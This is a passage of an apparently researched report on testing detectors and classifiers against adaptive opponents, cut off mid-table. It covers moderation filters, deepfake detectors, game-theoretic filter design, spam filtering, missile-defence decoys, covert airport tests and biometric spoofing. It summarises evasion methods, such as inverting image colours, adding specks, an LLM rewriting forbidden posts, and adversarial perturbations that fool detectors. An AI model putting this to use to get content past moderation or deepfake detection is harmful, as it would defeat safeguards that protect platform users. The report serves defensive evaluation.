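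These percentages exclude images that a service missed even before they were edited. Amazon's service missed 3.8% of the originals, so if it kept missing those, its total miss rate with inverted colours would be about 46%. The percentages also cover only one edit at a time, but a user can try several and keep whichever works.

The researchers tested OpenAI's service more widely because it is free. Inverting the colours of sexual, violent and self-harm images evaded detection for 34.7% of those the service had originally flagged. In another test, they raised the strength of each edit step by step, and for each of the four adjustable edits, some strength worked on 86–100% of the pornographic images. But that test did not require the edited images to stay similar to the originals, and a heavily blurred picture may show nothing recognisable, in which case "safe" is the right answer.

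The same doubt applies to the specks, but less strongly. The similarity score comes from a formula, and nobody tested whether people could still recognise the images. The results for inverted colours are more convincing because inversion leaves every outline in place.

A platform could respond by checking several altered versions of each upload, including one with inverted colours. This would probably stop the simplest tricks, but each extra check is another chance for a false alarm. If each check wrongly flags 1% of harmless images, five independent checks will together flag 4.9% of them. In practice, the checks would tend to make the same mistakes, so the increase would be smaller.

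### Deepfakes outside the laboratory

A deepfake is an image, recording or video that someone has generated or altered with AI so that it looks or sounds real. Early detectors were trained on collections that researchers had made. One of the largest came from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest that Facebook and its partners launched in 2019. Detectors often score very well on such collections, which researchers make by applying a limited set of techniques to carefully chosen videos.

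*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead uses material that people had encountered online in 2024 and suspected of being fake. The material includes 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites. The paper tests three publicly available detectors for each medium. The table shows the detectors' average area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

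| Material | Detectors' original test sets | Material from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 |

One of the video detectors averaged 0.96 on four older collections, including the one from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, but scored 0.63 on the new material. The best commercial products did better, with an accuracy of 78% on video, 89% on audio and 82% on images. The audio figure may be too high, because the researchers sometimes used commercial detectors to help decide which recordings were fake. The new collection is harder to classify than ordinary online material, since users tended to submit items they couldn't judge for themselves.

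Much of this gap is ordinary distribution shift. Two of the video detectors were 21 percentage points less accurate on videos from newer generators, but the difference shrank to about 5 points after retraining on some of the 2024 material. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) also showed that the public image detectors could do better than the first results suggested. With more careful tuning, one of the same methods reached 81% accuracy, almost level with the best commercial product.

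Background music made the audio detectors miss far more fakes, even after retraining. It is hard to tell whether this is evasion, because the file looks the same whether a forger added music to hide flaws or because videos often have it.

Newer tests have found similar gaps. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) collected 232 images and 173 videos from real political incidents. Several commercial tools did well on the images, but on the videos none was as accurate as a program that called everything fake. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that detectors with 99% accuracy on a well-known laboratory collection fell to 68.2% on real-world fakes. In *DF26* (2026), several detectors did little better than guessing on videos from modern generators, and people found these fakes harder to spot than older ones.

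In the most demanding of these tests, *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 detectors on 10,000 videos after simulating the compression that social networks apply to reposted videos. With each detector's threshold set to flag only 1% of real videos, the best one caught 14% of the fakes. If 1 video in 1,000 were fake, only about 1.4% of the videos it flagged would be fake. *LAION-Mobile* (2026) found similar results for still images, where no detector caught more than 3.8% of the fakes at the same false-alarm rate.

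Liu and colleagues also tested the same videos before and after compression, to separate its effect from that of unfamiliar generators and scenes. One detector's area under the curve fell from 0.98 on an older benchmark to 0.93 on the new videos, then to almost 0.5 after five rounds of compression, which erased the faint traces it relied on. That detector mainly needs training on reposted videos. Another detector's score fell from 0.74 to 0.63 on the new videos because the generators and scenes were unfamiliar. Compression lowered it by only another 0.06, so this detector mainly needs training on newer fakes.

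Unlike these comparisons, *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) studied deliberate attempts to fool particular detectors. The researchers made small changes to 24,000 real and generated images to mislead seven detectors at once, then tested the altered images on other detectors, all of which did worse. In one example, a commercial service classified a picture as fake with 70% confidence, but classified the altered version as real with 91% confidence.

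Like AutoAttack, this collection is only a minimum test, so passing it doesn't show that a detector is robust. The images were also uncompressed, and reposting might erase some of the changes that fooled the detectors. This may not matter much to a forger, because reposting can also erase the traces that reveal a fake. A forger who knows this can repost a video on purpose to evade detection.

### Innocent posts and harmless codes

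Neither Jian and colleagues nor Alecci and colleagues measured how often moderators flag innocent posts. A moderator that blocked everything would have scored perfectly in both studies, so a platform that used either study as its only test would reward excessive removal.

Tightening a filter to catch more forbidden posts can also remove many more innocent ones. Suppose a platform receives 10 million posts a day, of which 10,000 are forbidden. Its filter catches 80% of those and wrongly removes 0.5% of the rest, which is about 50,000 innocent posts. The platform then lowers the filter's threshold for removing a post, which raises these rates to 90% and 2%. The filter now catches another 1,000 forbidden posts a day and removes about 150,000 more innocent ones.

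Some removals of legitimate speech are deliberate. After the Christchurch attack, Facebook banned the video, including copies shared to raise awareness and excerpts in news reports. Rosen acknowledges that some people posted it to denounce the violence. The ban made matching simpler because the software no longer had to sort uploads by purpose. The 1.2 million blocked uploads therefore include an unknown number from people who opposed the attack.

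Deepfake detectors can harm honest users by labeling real footage as fake. One of the leading detectors in the test by Liu and colleagues wrongly flagged 44% of real videos at its standard setting. Its false-alarm rate was 39 percentage points higher for real videos with camera effects, such as the lens going in and out of focus, than for other real videos. These effects are common in phone footage, so someone who films a real crime or air strike in a hurry may be especially likely to be falsely accused of faking the video.

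Harmless users also adopt coded words. Fillies and colleagues cite interviews in which TikTok creators gave 70 examples of coded language, though such interviews can't show how common harmless use is. Suppose a code word appears in 1,000 posts a day, 900 of them harmful. If a filter removes every post with the word, 90% of the posts it removes are harmful. Then people who write about suicide prevention start using the word for fear that the platform will remove posts with the ordinary term, adding 20,000 harmless posts a day. Now only 4.3% of the removed posts are harmful. Dropping the filter would let the 900 harmful posts through, but keeping it would probably lead the people writing about suicide prevention to switch to another word.

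## How can an opponent's choices be modelled mathematically?

A platform choosing a filter should allow for how users will respond. It can do this with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices.

A model of such a contest has to specify four things:

- what each side gains or loses from each outcome
- who chooses first, and whether anyone can change their choice later
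- what each side knows about the other
- what it costs the opponent to evade.

Changing any of these, such as the order of moves, can change which classifier is best. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that the defender has a large advantage if the attacker must go first, because the defender can then collect examples of the attack and train on them.

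### Two detectors and two tactics

Suppose an opponent has two tactics and a defender has two detectors, which catch different shares of attempts:

| | Tactic 1 | Tactic 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 95% | 40% |
| Detector B | 50% | 80% |

The defender can run only one detector on each case, perhaps because running both would cause too many false alarms. Both sides know these rates, and the opponent can switch tactics for free. The defender wants to catch as many attempts as possible and the opponent wants the opposite. Such a game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, is called zero-sum. (It treats all attempts as equally important, so it leaves out opponents who save a trick for high stakes.)

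Detector A catches 95% of attempts that use tactic 1 and 40% of those that use tactic 2. Detector B catches 50% and 80%. In past data, 90% of attempts used tactic 1 and the rest used tactic 2. On a benchmark made from that data, A scores 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%, and B scores 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 80% = 53%. But once the opponent learns that A is running, it will use only tactic 2, and A will catch 40% of attempts. If the defender runs B, the opponent's best reply is tactic 1, and B will catch 50%. B is therefore better against an opponent who adapts, despite scoring 36.5 points lower on the benchmark.

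The defender can do better still by choosing a detector at random for each case. Let *q* be the share of cases that go to A. The catch rates are then

tactic 1: 95*q* + 50(1 − *q*) = 50 + 45*q*

tactic 2: 40*q* + 80(1 − *q*) = 80 − 40*q*

Using A more often raises the catch rate against tactic 1 and lowers it against tactic 2. The opponent will choose whichever tactic has the lower catch rate, so the defender should make the lower rate as high as possible, which happens when the two rates are equal. Setting 50 + 45*q* = 80 − 40*q* gives *q* = 30/85, or about 35%, and a catch rate of about 66% against either tactic.

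| Share of cases sent to A | Tactic 1 caught | Tactic 2 caught | Guaranteed | Score on past data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 80% | 50% | 53% |
| 20% | 59% | 72% | 59% | 60% |
| 35% | 66% | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| 50% | 73% | 60% | 60% | 71% |
| 100% | 95% | 40% | 40% | 89.5% |

The opponent can likewise limit the defender to 66%, whichever detector the defender runs, by using tactic 1 in about 47% of attempts. Neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, a situation known as a Nash equilibrium.

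Mixing raises the guarantee by 16 points over B alone without improving either detector. It works because the opponent has to choose a tactic before knowing which detector it will face. A fixed test set cannot show this benefit, because a mixture's score on fixed cases always lies between the two detectors' scores. Dritsoula (2017) notes that most of the security games researchers have studied have a unique equilibrium of this mixed kind, which justifies randomising.

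The 66% guarantee holds even if the opponent knows both detectors, all four catch rates and the 35% figure. It fails if the opponent can see which detector is running on a particular case. The opponent then uses tactic 2 against A and tactic 1 against B, and the mixture catches only 46%, which is worse than always running B. Mixing remains better than always running B unless the opponent sees the choice in more than about 82% of attempts. Picking a detector only once a day is risky, because the opponent could send a harmless-looking probe each morning to find out which one is running.

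### When is evasion worth its cost?

Real tactics usually cost something. A rational opponent switches only if the gain exceeds the cost:

(chance of passing after the change − chance before it) × value of passing > cost of the change

Suppose passing is worth $1,000 to the opponent. Against detector A, switching from tactic 1 to tactic 2 raises the chance of passing from 5% to 60%, which is worth $550. If tactic 2 costs $600 more, the opponent won't switch, and A will keep catching 95% of attempts.

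If tactic 2 costs only $200 more, the opponent will switch to it when A runs alone, but the defender can still benefit from the extra cost. Suppose the defender sends 58% of cases to A and the opponent knows it. Tactic 1 then passes 23.9% of the time and earns $239 on average. Tactic 2 passes 43.2% of the time and earns $432 on average, or $232 after the extra cost. The opponent therefore slightly prefers tactic 1, and the defender catches 76% of cases instead of 66%.

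This policy depends on a good estimate of the opponent's costs. If tactic 2 really costs only $100 more, the opponent will choose it, and the defender will catch just 57%. With the 35% mixture, the defender gives up the chance of catching 76% but catches 66% whatever the tactics cost.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) builds a general theory on the same decision rule. A "jury" publishes a classifier, and each "contestant", who knows how it works, may alter their features at a cost. The jury wants to classify contestants by their original features. For example, the number of books in the parents' home predicts how well a child does at school, but if a school used it for admissions, parents could buy many books that nobody reads.

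Suppose an online marketplace admits sellers according to their number of good reviews. In past data, fraudulent sellers were spread evenly between 0 and 30 reviews and every honest seller had at least 31, so a threshold of 31 classifies the past data perfectly. But a fake review costs $10, and admission is worth $200 to any seller. A fraudster with 12 real reviews can buy the 19 more they need for $190 and make a profit, but one with 11 would need 20, which would cost $200 and leave no profit. The fraudsters with 12 to 30 real reviews, 61% of the total, will therefore all get in.

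If the marketplace raises the threshold to 50, even a fraudster with 30 real reviews would have to spend $200, so no fraudster will buy fake ones. An honest seller with 31 needs only 19 more, and will pay $190 for them. The classifier is perfect again, but only because honest sellers with 31 to 49 reviews now buy fake ones. If they refuse to cheat, the marketplace will reject them all. The right threshold also depends on the price of fake reviews. If they fall to $5 each, about 65% of fraudsters will get past a threshold of 50.

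Inspections can raise the cost of evasion. Models of *strategic classification* usually focus on the classifier, and *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies the risk of an audit as a deterrent they leave out. Suppose the marketplace checks one seller in five, and anyone caught with fake reviews loses $500. Faking then costs an extra $100 on average. At the original price of $10 per review, a threshold of 40 is enough to keep every fraudster out, and honest sellers with 40 to 49 reviews no longer have to buy any.

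With many features, finding the best classifier can be easy or practically impossible, depending on the costs. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for "separable" costs, where each set of features has a score and the cost of moving from one set to another is the difference between their scores. The best classifier is then a threshold on the score, raised to allow for the cost contestants will accept. For costs in general, they prove that even getting very close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so no fast method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) strengthens this result by showing that no fast method can always find even a classifier that is better than its near neighbours, unless another unlikely equality between classes of problems (P = PLS) holds.

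### Filters that anticipate the spammer

Spam filtering was one of the first tests of these ideas. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) started with an ordinary filter that adds up the evidence from each word in an email. They then calculated which changes would get each spam message past the filter with the smallest loss to the spammer. In their main example, the spammer gained 20 units for getting a message through and lost 1 for each added word, so adding more than 20 words always led to a net loss.

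Next, they built a filter that accounts for these changes. For each incoming email, the filter identifies which spam messages the spammer would have turned into that email and adds up their probabilities. The table shows how many of 481 spam messages each filter missed when a false alarm counted as ten times as bad as a miss.

| What the spammer did | Missed by the ordinary filter | Missed by the filter that expects changes |
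|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not reported |
| Added words | 481 | 93 |
| Replaced words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The new filter achieved this improvement without flagging more legitimate email. The ordinary filter wrongly flagged 2 of 2,412 legitimate messages, while the new filter flagged none when the spammer added words and one when the spammer used synonyms.

These results depend on strong assumptions: each side knows the other's costs and payoffs, the spammer believes the filter is still the ordinary one, and the new filter is designed for a spammer who always makes the lowest-cost changes that work. As a result, if the ordinary filter would catch a spam message and disguising it would be worth the cost to the spammer, the new filter's formula gives a probability of zero that the spammer would send it unaltered. A spammer who sent it unaltered anyway would get through. An engineer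 could fix this by running the ordinary filter as well, but the example shows that a model can fail badly when an opponent is less clever than expected.

Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides keep adapting, and in the word-adding game they never settled on fixed strategies. The spammer added words typical of innocent email, the filter learned to discount those words, and the spammer dropped them. When the filter began to treat the words as innocent again, the spammer resumed adding them. The filter's performance alternated between two levels.

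*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) treats the defender as the leader in a Stackelberg game, who chooses first, and the opponent as the follower, who sees that choice and responds. The defender works out the opponent's best response to each possible filter, then picks the filter that performs best after that response. The marketplace chose its threshold of 50 this way.

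Their model doesn't have to be zero-sum. A fraudster wants profit, while an email company wants to catch spam without blocking real mail, and these goals aren't exact opposites. A defender who assumes that the opponent wants only to cause as much harm as possible may prepare for attacks that would earn the opponent nothing. The worst-case error used in research on adversarial examples is based on this assumption, and it also puts no penalty on changes within the allowed limit.

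Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on 400 old emails at a time and tested them on later mail from four collections. Their best Stackelberg filter, which models the defender as moving first, did significantly better than a standard filter in 69 comparisons and worse in 6. It did better than a version that assumed a purely hostile sender in 48 comparisons and worse in 9. Against a filter based on simultaneous choices, it did better in only 16 comparisons and worse in 14, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether modelling the defender as moving first helps. The advantage over standard filters shrank with more training data and was small on a collection that covered only three months.

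This is useful evidence because the emails were real and in date order. But the spammers were responding to other companies' filters, not the ones in the experiment. The results show that these filters coped better with several years of change in email, which is easier than coping with spammers who have studied the filters.

### What happens when the defender keeps retraining?

Many defenders wait for an opponent to respond, then collect new data and retrain, rather than calculating the response in advance. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when this succeeds. Their theory covers any prediction that changes what it predicts. For example, when a bank forecasts that a customer will default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Strategic classification is a special case of this theory.

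Let *θ* stand for a classifier's settings and *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of cases that appears once people have responded to that classifier. The performative risk is

PR(*θ*) = E[ *L*(*x*, *y*; *θ*) ], with cases drawn from *D*(*θ*)

To compare values of *θ* when an opponent adapts, engineers have to score each classifier on the cases the opponent would produce in response to it, rather than on the single fixed distribution that an ordinary benchmark uses.

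A classifier is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from its use would leave it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable classifier if *εβ*/*γ* < 1, where *ε* measures how far the data move when the classifier's settings change, *β* how abruptly the slope of the loss can change, and *γ* how strongly the loss curves. If the ratio is 0.5, each round at least halves the distance to the stable classifier, so ten rounds reduce it to less than a thousandth of its initial value. If the ratio is above 1, retraining may never settle. In a simulation of loan applicants who altered their records, retraining settled within a few rounds when records were hard to alter and failed to settle when they were very easy to alter.

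The two-detector game violates the condition. If the defender runs A, the opponent switches to tactic 2. B does better on the new data, so the defender changes to B, and the opponent goes back to tactic 1. A then does better, so the defender switches back. If the opponent always adapts at once, the defender's catch rate alternates between 40% and 50%, averaging 45%. Keeping B throughout would have caught 50%.

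A stable classifier may not be the best one. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable and best classifiers are close when the data respond weakly to the classifier, but *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor's forecasts can match what happens after its release while its performative risk is as high as possible. Similarly, a defender who always runs detector A and forecasts a catch rate of 40% will be exactly right, although no other policy has a lower guaranteed catch rate.

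### Opponents who know less or choose badly

Perfect knowledge is often an unrealistic assumption. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, criticised Dalvi and colleagues for making it, and studied an attacker who has to work out how to beat a classifier without such knowledge. Vorobeychik and Li, in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, generalised this work and analysed defenders who randomise.

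Roussillon and Loiseau (2021) model a defender who doesn't know what the attacker wants, only how likely each possible aim is. The number of possible classifiers is very large, but they prove that the equilibria can be described by threshold classifiers with only a few parameters. This makes the problem much more manageable, though someone still has to supply the probabilities.

There is less work on opponents who make mistakes. *The double-edged sword of behavioral responses in strategic classification*, by Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, combines theory with user studies of how people respond to classifiers. Such mistakes can change the defender's best strategy in the two-detector game. Suppose some attempts come from opponents who choose the best tactic, and the rest come from people who keep their old habits and use tactic 1 in 90% of their attempts. The defender should always run A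 if fewer than about 48% of attempts come from the first group, and use the 35% mixture if more do. A defender therefore needs to know both how many opponents adapt and how well they could do it.

### How strong an attacker should testers assume?

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, which is easy to change. Many security researchers apply Kerckhoffs's principle to classifiers by testing them against an attacker who has a full copy. In the two-detector game, the random choice for each case works like a key, so the defender can publish everything else and still catch 66%. Most classifiers have no such key, so anyone who obtains a copy can search it for errors for as long as they like.

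Hardt and colleagues give two reasons to expect secrecy to fail. Details of a classifier may leak, and outsiders can often learn how it works from its decisions. Re-tests of published defences also support the principle, since many that had looked strong failed against attackers who knew how they worked. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence must withstand both existing and future attacks, and a tester who assumes a weak attacker can't say much about the future ones.

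Gilmer and colleagues object to how researchers usually model attackers. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would be limited to changes too small to notice, and found no compelling example. People who illegally stream a boxing match have to get it past copyright software, but their viewers will accept a cropped picture or a large border. These streamers have far more freedom than the usual rules allow, so the objection doesn't imply that real attackers are weak.

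Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use simple tactics, and that defenders should therefore consider what each attack costs. They found no case stemming from adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm. They also examined phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords) from a security company's detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about 9,000 of them. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and in a small sample of the others, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades.

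This evidence is weaker than it looks. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) describes the 9,000 pages as having evaded the detector, but the original researchers' slides say that the detector could not classify them confidently and passed them to experts. The sample would therefore exclude any page that the detector misclassified with high confidence. An incident database can also miss attacks, because a victim may never learn why a classifier failed. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves say "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

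Their evidence on the money and effort an attack takes is more convincing. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, teams had to use as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than an algorithm. Counting queries, as many research papers do, would rank the winners' attack as more efficient, but a criminal short of time might prefer the third-place team's. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

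Laboratory attacks can also be harder to carry out on real services. Papers have reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* finds that such attacks work less well on commercial cloud services, and attributes the difference to common mistakes in the earlier tests. Many real systems have several layers. Miao (2023) found that an old evasion technique still beat one of the two classifiers in Google's phishing-page detector, but a phishing page has to get past both.

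*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that attackers can adapt by trial and error without computing gradients. Jian and colleagues' language model rewrote forbidden posts without gradients, automating what the contest teams had done with their own expertise. Measurements from 2021 may therefore overstate the effort an attack takes now.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. A test against the strongest attacker within a stated limit is meant to find a catch rate the defender can count on, like the 66% in the two-detector game. A test based on likely costs is meant to find the catch rate the defender should expect, which might be 76%. The expected rate is more useful for deciding how much to spend on a defence, as long as the cost estimate is right. In that example, a $100 error in the estimate lowered the catch rate from 76%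 to 57%.

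## How do missile defence, airport security and biometrics test against deception?

Testing a defence against an adaptive opponent requires someone to play that opponent and a decision about how much they may do. Governments have run such tests for decades on missile interceptors, airport checkpoints, fingerprint readers and whole armies. They have made very different choices, which affect what their scores mean.

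### A warhead among balloons

The United States tests its defence against intercontinental missiles by launching a target missile and trying to hit its dummy warhead. The Missile Defense Agency, which develops the defence, also plays the attacker, choosing the target, the decoys and the launch time.

Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Each releases a kill vehicle, a small craft that destroys a warhead by colliding with it in space. According to *The Golden Dome Proposal* (Lamb, 2026), a set of slides on the missile shield that President Trump wants to build, an attacking missile's motors burn for about three minutes, the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, and it then falls through the atmosphere in about 30 seconds. The coasting phase gives the defence the most time, but it is also when decoys work best.

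In the atmosphere, a light decoy soon gives itself away, because air slows it more than it slows a warhead. The deceleration from drag is

*C* × *A* × *ρ* × *v*² / (2*m*)

where *ρ* is the density of the air, *v* the object's speed, *A* its cross-section, *m* its mass, and *C* a number that depends on its shape. Suppose a balloon has the size and shape of a 500-kilogram warhead but weighs one kilogram. At the same speed in the same air, drag slows the balloon 500 times as strongly. In space *ρ* is practically zero, so drag slows neither of them. Gravity still acts on both, but it accelerates all objects equally, whatever their mass. A balloon and a warhead that leave the missile together therefore follow the same path until they meet the air. According to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by a group that Lamb chaired, the atmosphere would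 strip away light decoys only about 10 seconds before the warhead explodes.

A metal-coated balloon can look like a warhead to radar, infrared sensors and cameras at once, so Jones's advice to look through several channels may not help much. The attacker can also put the warhead inside a balloon so that it looks like a decoy. Spent rocket stages and other debris add to the confusion without any extra effort by the attacker.

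According to the study, the defence would fire four or five interceptors at each object it couldn't rule out. At four each, the stock of 44 interceptors covers 11 objects, so a single missile carrying a warhead and ten convincing balloons could use it up. Firing more interceptors at one object helps only if they fail for different reasons. If each has a 55% chance of hitting and their failures are independent, all four will miss only 4% of the time. But if all four aim at the same balloon, the warhead gets through however accurate they are.

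### What the intercept tests measured

The interceptors destroyed their targets in 11 of the 20 tests between 1999 and the study's publication. Some tests included decoys, but the agency made them much brighter or much dimmer than the target and programmed the interceptor in advance to tell them apart by brightness. The agency scheduled every successful test for a time when the sun would light up the target against a dark background. Only two tests used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile, and none involved several missiles at once. As of 2021, no test had included what the Pentagon calls complex countermeasures.

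A hit under these conditions is an engineering achievement, but it shows only that the interceptor can strike an object after the agency has supplied a description of its appearance. The tests are weak static attacks, in the terms used for published software defences.

Earlier reviewers had made the same criticism. In 2012 the National Academies reported that the hardest problem for this kind of defence was telling warheads from other objects. In 2010 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, suggested giving outside laboratories full knowledge of the agency's programmes so that they could act as a red team, which would have been an adaptive attack. The agency released an unclassified summary of JASON's advice seven years later.

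The Missile Defense Agency disputes the criticism. It disagreed with the conclusion of the physicists' study when the first edition appeared, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022). The argument resumed in October 2025, after the film *A House of Dynamite* showed an interceptor missing a nuclear missile. Bloomberg, cited in a letter from Senator Markey's office, reported that the agency disputed the film's portrayal in an internal memo and said the interceptors had hit every target for more than a decade.

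The memo's claim and the figure of 11 out of 20 can both be right, because the failures came early and all four tests from 2014 to 2023 succeeded. But four successes are weak evidence of near-perfect reliability, since a system with a true success rate of 50% would hit four times in a row about 6% of the time. If the later tests were also scripted, they have the same gap as the earlier ones.

Some defenders argue that the scripting matters less than critics think. In The Daily Signal, Henry Obering, a former director of the agency, and the analyst Rebeccah Heinrichs say that real crews would also have some idea of when an attack was coming, and that the kill vehicle has picked out the warhead amid decoys and debris in tests. The first point is fair, since intelligence agencies might well notice launch preparations. The second depends on whether the decoys resembled the warhead, since decoys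 that look nothing like it make for a poor test.

The Pentagon's testing office takes a position between these. *Missile Defense System*, from the 2025 report of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, states that GMD has demonstrated that it can defend the country against a small number of missiles "employing simple countermeasures". The office also finds that tests have included too little variety in realistic countermeasures and sizes of attack, and that the Missile Defense Agency often designs flight tests to show off a particular new capability. The physicists say nobody has shown that GMD works against realistic threats. That conflicts with the testing office's finding only if North Korea's countermeasures are simple, which neither side can prove in public.

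The US Missile Defense Agency has reasons to keep its tests easy. Each test costs $200 million to $300 million, so the agency can't run many. It also says that testing sends other countries a credible message that the United States can shoot down their missiles. A public failure would undermine that message, even if engineers learned more from it than from a success.

### Hidden weapons at the checkpoint

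Airport testers have much more freedom. In a covert test, someone poses as a passenger and tries to get a gun or fake bomb through security, on their body or in a bag. The screeners aren't supposed to know about the test. Testers score it by whether anyone finds the item.

The best-known result is from June 2015, when ABC News' *Undercover DHS Tests Find Widespread Security Failures* reported that undercover teams from the Department of Homeland Security had got prohibited items through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. Officials confirmed the figure to CNN, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*. If the 70 tests were a fair sample, the checkpoints' true detection rate was probably between 1% and 12%. The sample is small, but checkpoints that usually detected such items would almost never miss 67 of 70 by chance.

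The department's inspector general, John Roth, couldn't discuss the classified figures in public, but in testimony to Congress that November (*TSA*, Roth 2015) he called the results "disappointing and troubling" and said they were consistent across eight airports. The testers were auditors with no special knowledge or training. A skilled smuggler with time to practise might have done better, though testers have the advantage of risking only embarrassment if a screener catches them.

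*TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) cited an unnamed source who said that checkpoints had failed later tests more than half the time. Asked whether the failure rate was 80%, the source answered, "You are in the ballpark." The improvement from 96% may be real, but neither figure is official, and the two rounds may have used different items and hiding places.

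In July 2025 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US checkpoints, began letting passengers keep their shoes on. An audit using undercover testers then found that its scanners couldn't screen shoes effectively, according to WTOP's *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its shoes-on policy* (2026). The weakness came from a publicly reported rule change, so opponents didn't need inside knowledge to suspect it.

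### Why certified scanners fail covert tests

Checkpoints do so badly even though every scanner has to pass a government test. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a December 2019 report by Congress's auditors, describes the procedure. TSA specifies which threats each type of scanner must detect, what share of them it must catch and the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. A government laboratory then checks whether the manufacturer's machine meets these requirements. TSA also tries new machines at a few airports before buying them in quantity.

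A covert test measures how well the whole checkpoint works, while certification measures only one part of it. Suppose a scanner raises an alarm for 90% of hidden weapons, officers respond with a proper search 70% of the time, and a proper search finds the weapon 60% of the time. If the steps are independent, the checkpoint finds only 38% of the weapons. Improving the scanner to 99% would raise that to only 42%. In one of the 2015 tests, an undercover agent set off the metal detector, but the screener who patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back.

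Scanners can also get worse after certification. When the Department of Homeland Security checked a sample of explosive-trace detectors and bottled-liquid scanners in 2015 and 2016, some no longer met the requirements. TSA can't use live explosives or imitations to test scanners at airports, so it measures things like image quality. In February 2026 it told GAO that it had run these tests on its body scanners, but GAO had not yet seen the results.

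Airport security needs both certification scores and covert test scores. A covert test can show that a checkpoint fails, but 70 attempts are too few to measure a scanner's detection rate for dozens of explosives. Certification also limits false alarms, which covert tests don't measure.

### When screeners recognise the test

Covert tests lose much of their value if the screeners know about them. GAO's April 2019 report, also titled *Aviation Security*, provides unusually good evidence of this. TSA had local airport staff and visitors sent by headquarters each run the same test scenarios. GAO examined about 15,600 tests from October 2016 to March 2018. At checkpoints, the visitors recorded lower detection rates than the local staff in all three six-month periods, and the gap was larger than TSA's own limit for reliable results.

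The auditors also saw how screeners could tell they were being tested. At one airport, the official in charge stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener said staff often recognised the test because local officials hid the forbidden items in the same bag every time. Screeners who look for that bag do well on the test by using a clue that a real attacker wouldn't provide, much as the digit detector did when it relied on black borders.

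In 2006, TSA officials compromised covert tests of access to secure areas by emailing airports a warning that revealed the testers' methods and described one of the testers, according to Defense Daily.

The choice of tests can be as misleading as the way testers run them. TSA's 2016 risk assessment listed 20 ways of attacking through the faster lanes for travellers it had judged low-risk. Only one of the 30 scenarios that its operations office chose for the following year used those lanes. The office chose scenarios mainly by its own judgement of which procedures screeners tended to get wrong. This is a sensible way to plan training, but it doesn't predict well how terrorists would attack.

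Finding a weakness doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. From 2015 onwards, TSA's inspectors submitted nine vulnerabilities to a new repair process, and by September 2018 the agency had formally resolved none of them. After the 2025 audit, the department restricted a key finding to 13 people. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, none of TSA's leaders was among them, so the auditors couldn't discuss the problem with the agency that had to solve it. Keeping such a finding from terrorists is reasonable, but here the secrecy also made the weakness harder to fix.

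### Fake faces and the worst kind of fake

A biometric system recognises people by physical features, usually a fingerprint or face. An opponent can try to unlock someone else's phone with a copy of the owner's fingerprint, a mask or a photograph. Engineers call this a presentation attack, because the opponent presents the fake to the sensor in the ordinary way. In 2002 Tsutomu Matsumoto and colleagues in Japan showed that gelatine fingers could fool all 11 fingerprint systems they tried.

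Laboratories now test for such attacks under an international standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3. The laboratory's staff play the opponent, make or buy many kinds of fake, and present each kind repeatedly. They also present real fingers or faces, to count false alarms. The standard groups fakes into "species", which are fakes made by the same method, and requires a separate miss rate for each:

miss rate for one species = fakes of that species that pass as real / attempts with that species

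The standard's name for this is the attack presentation classification error rate. Testers then report the highest rate among species that take similar skill, time and money to make. The table shows why, using invented results for a face-recognition system.

| Kind of fake | Attempts | Passed as real | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph | 500 | 0 | 0% |
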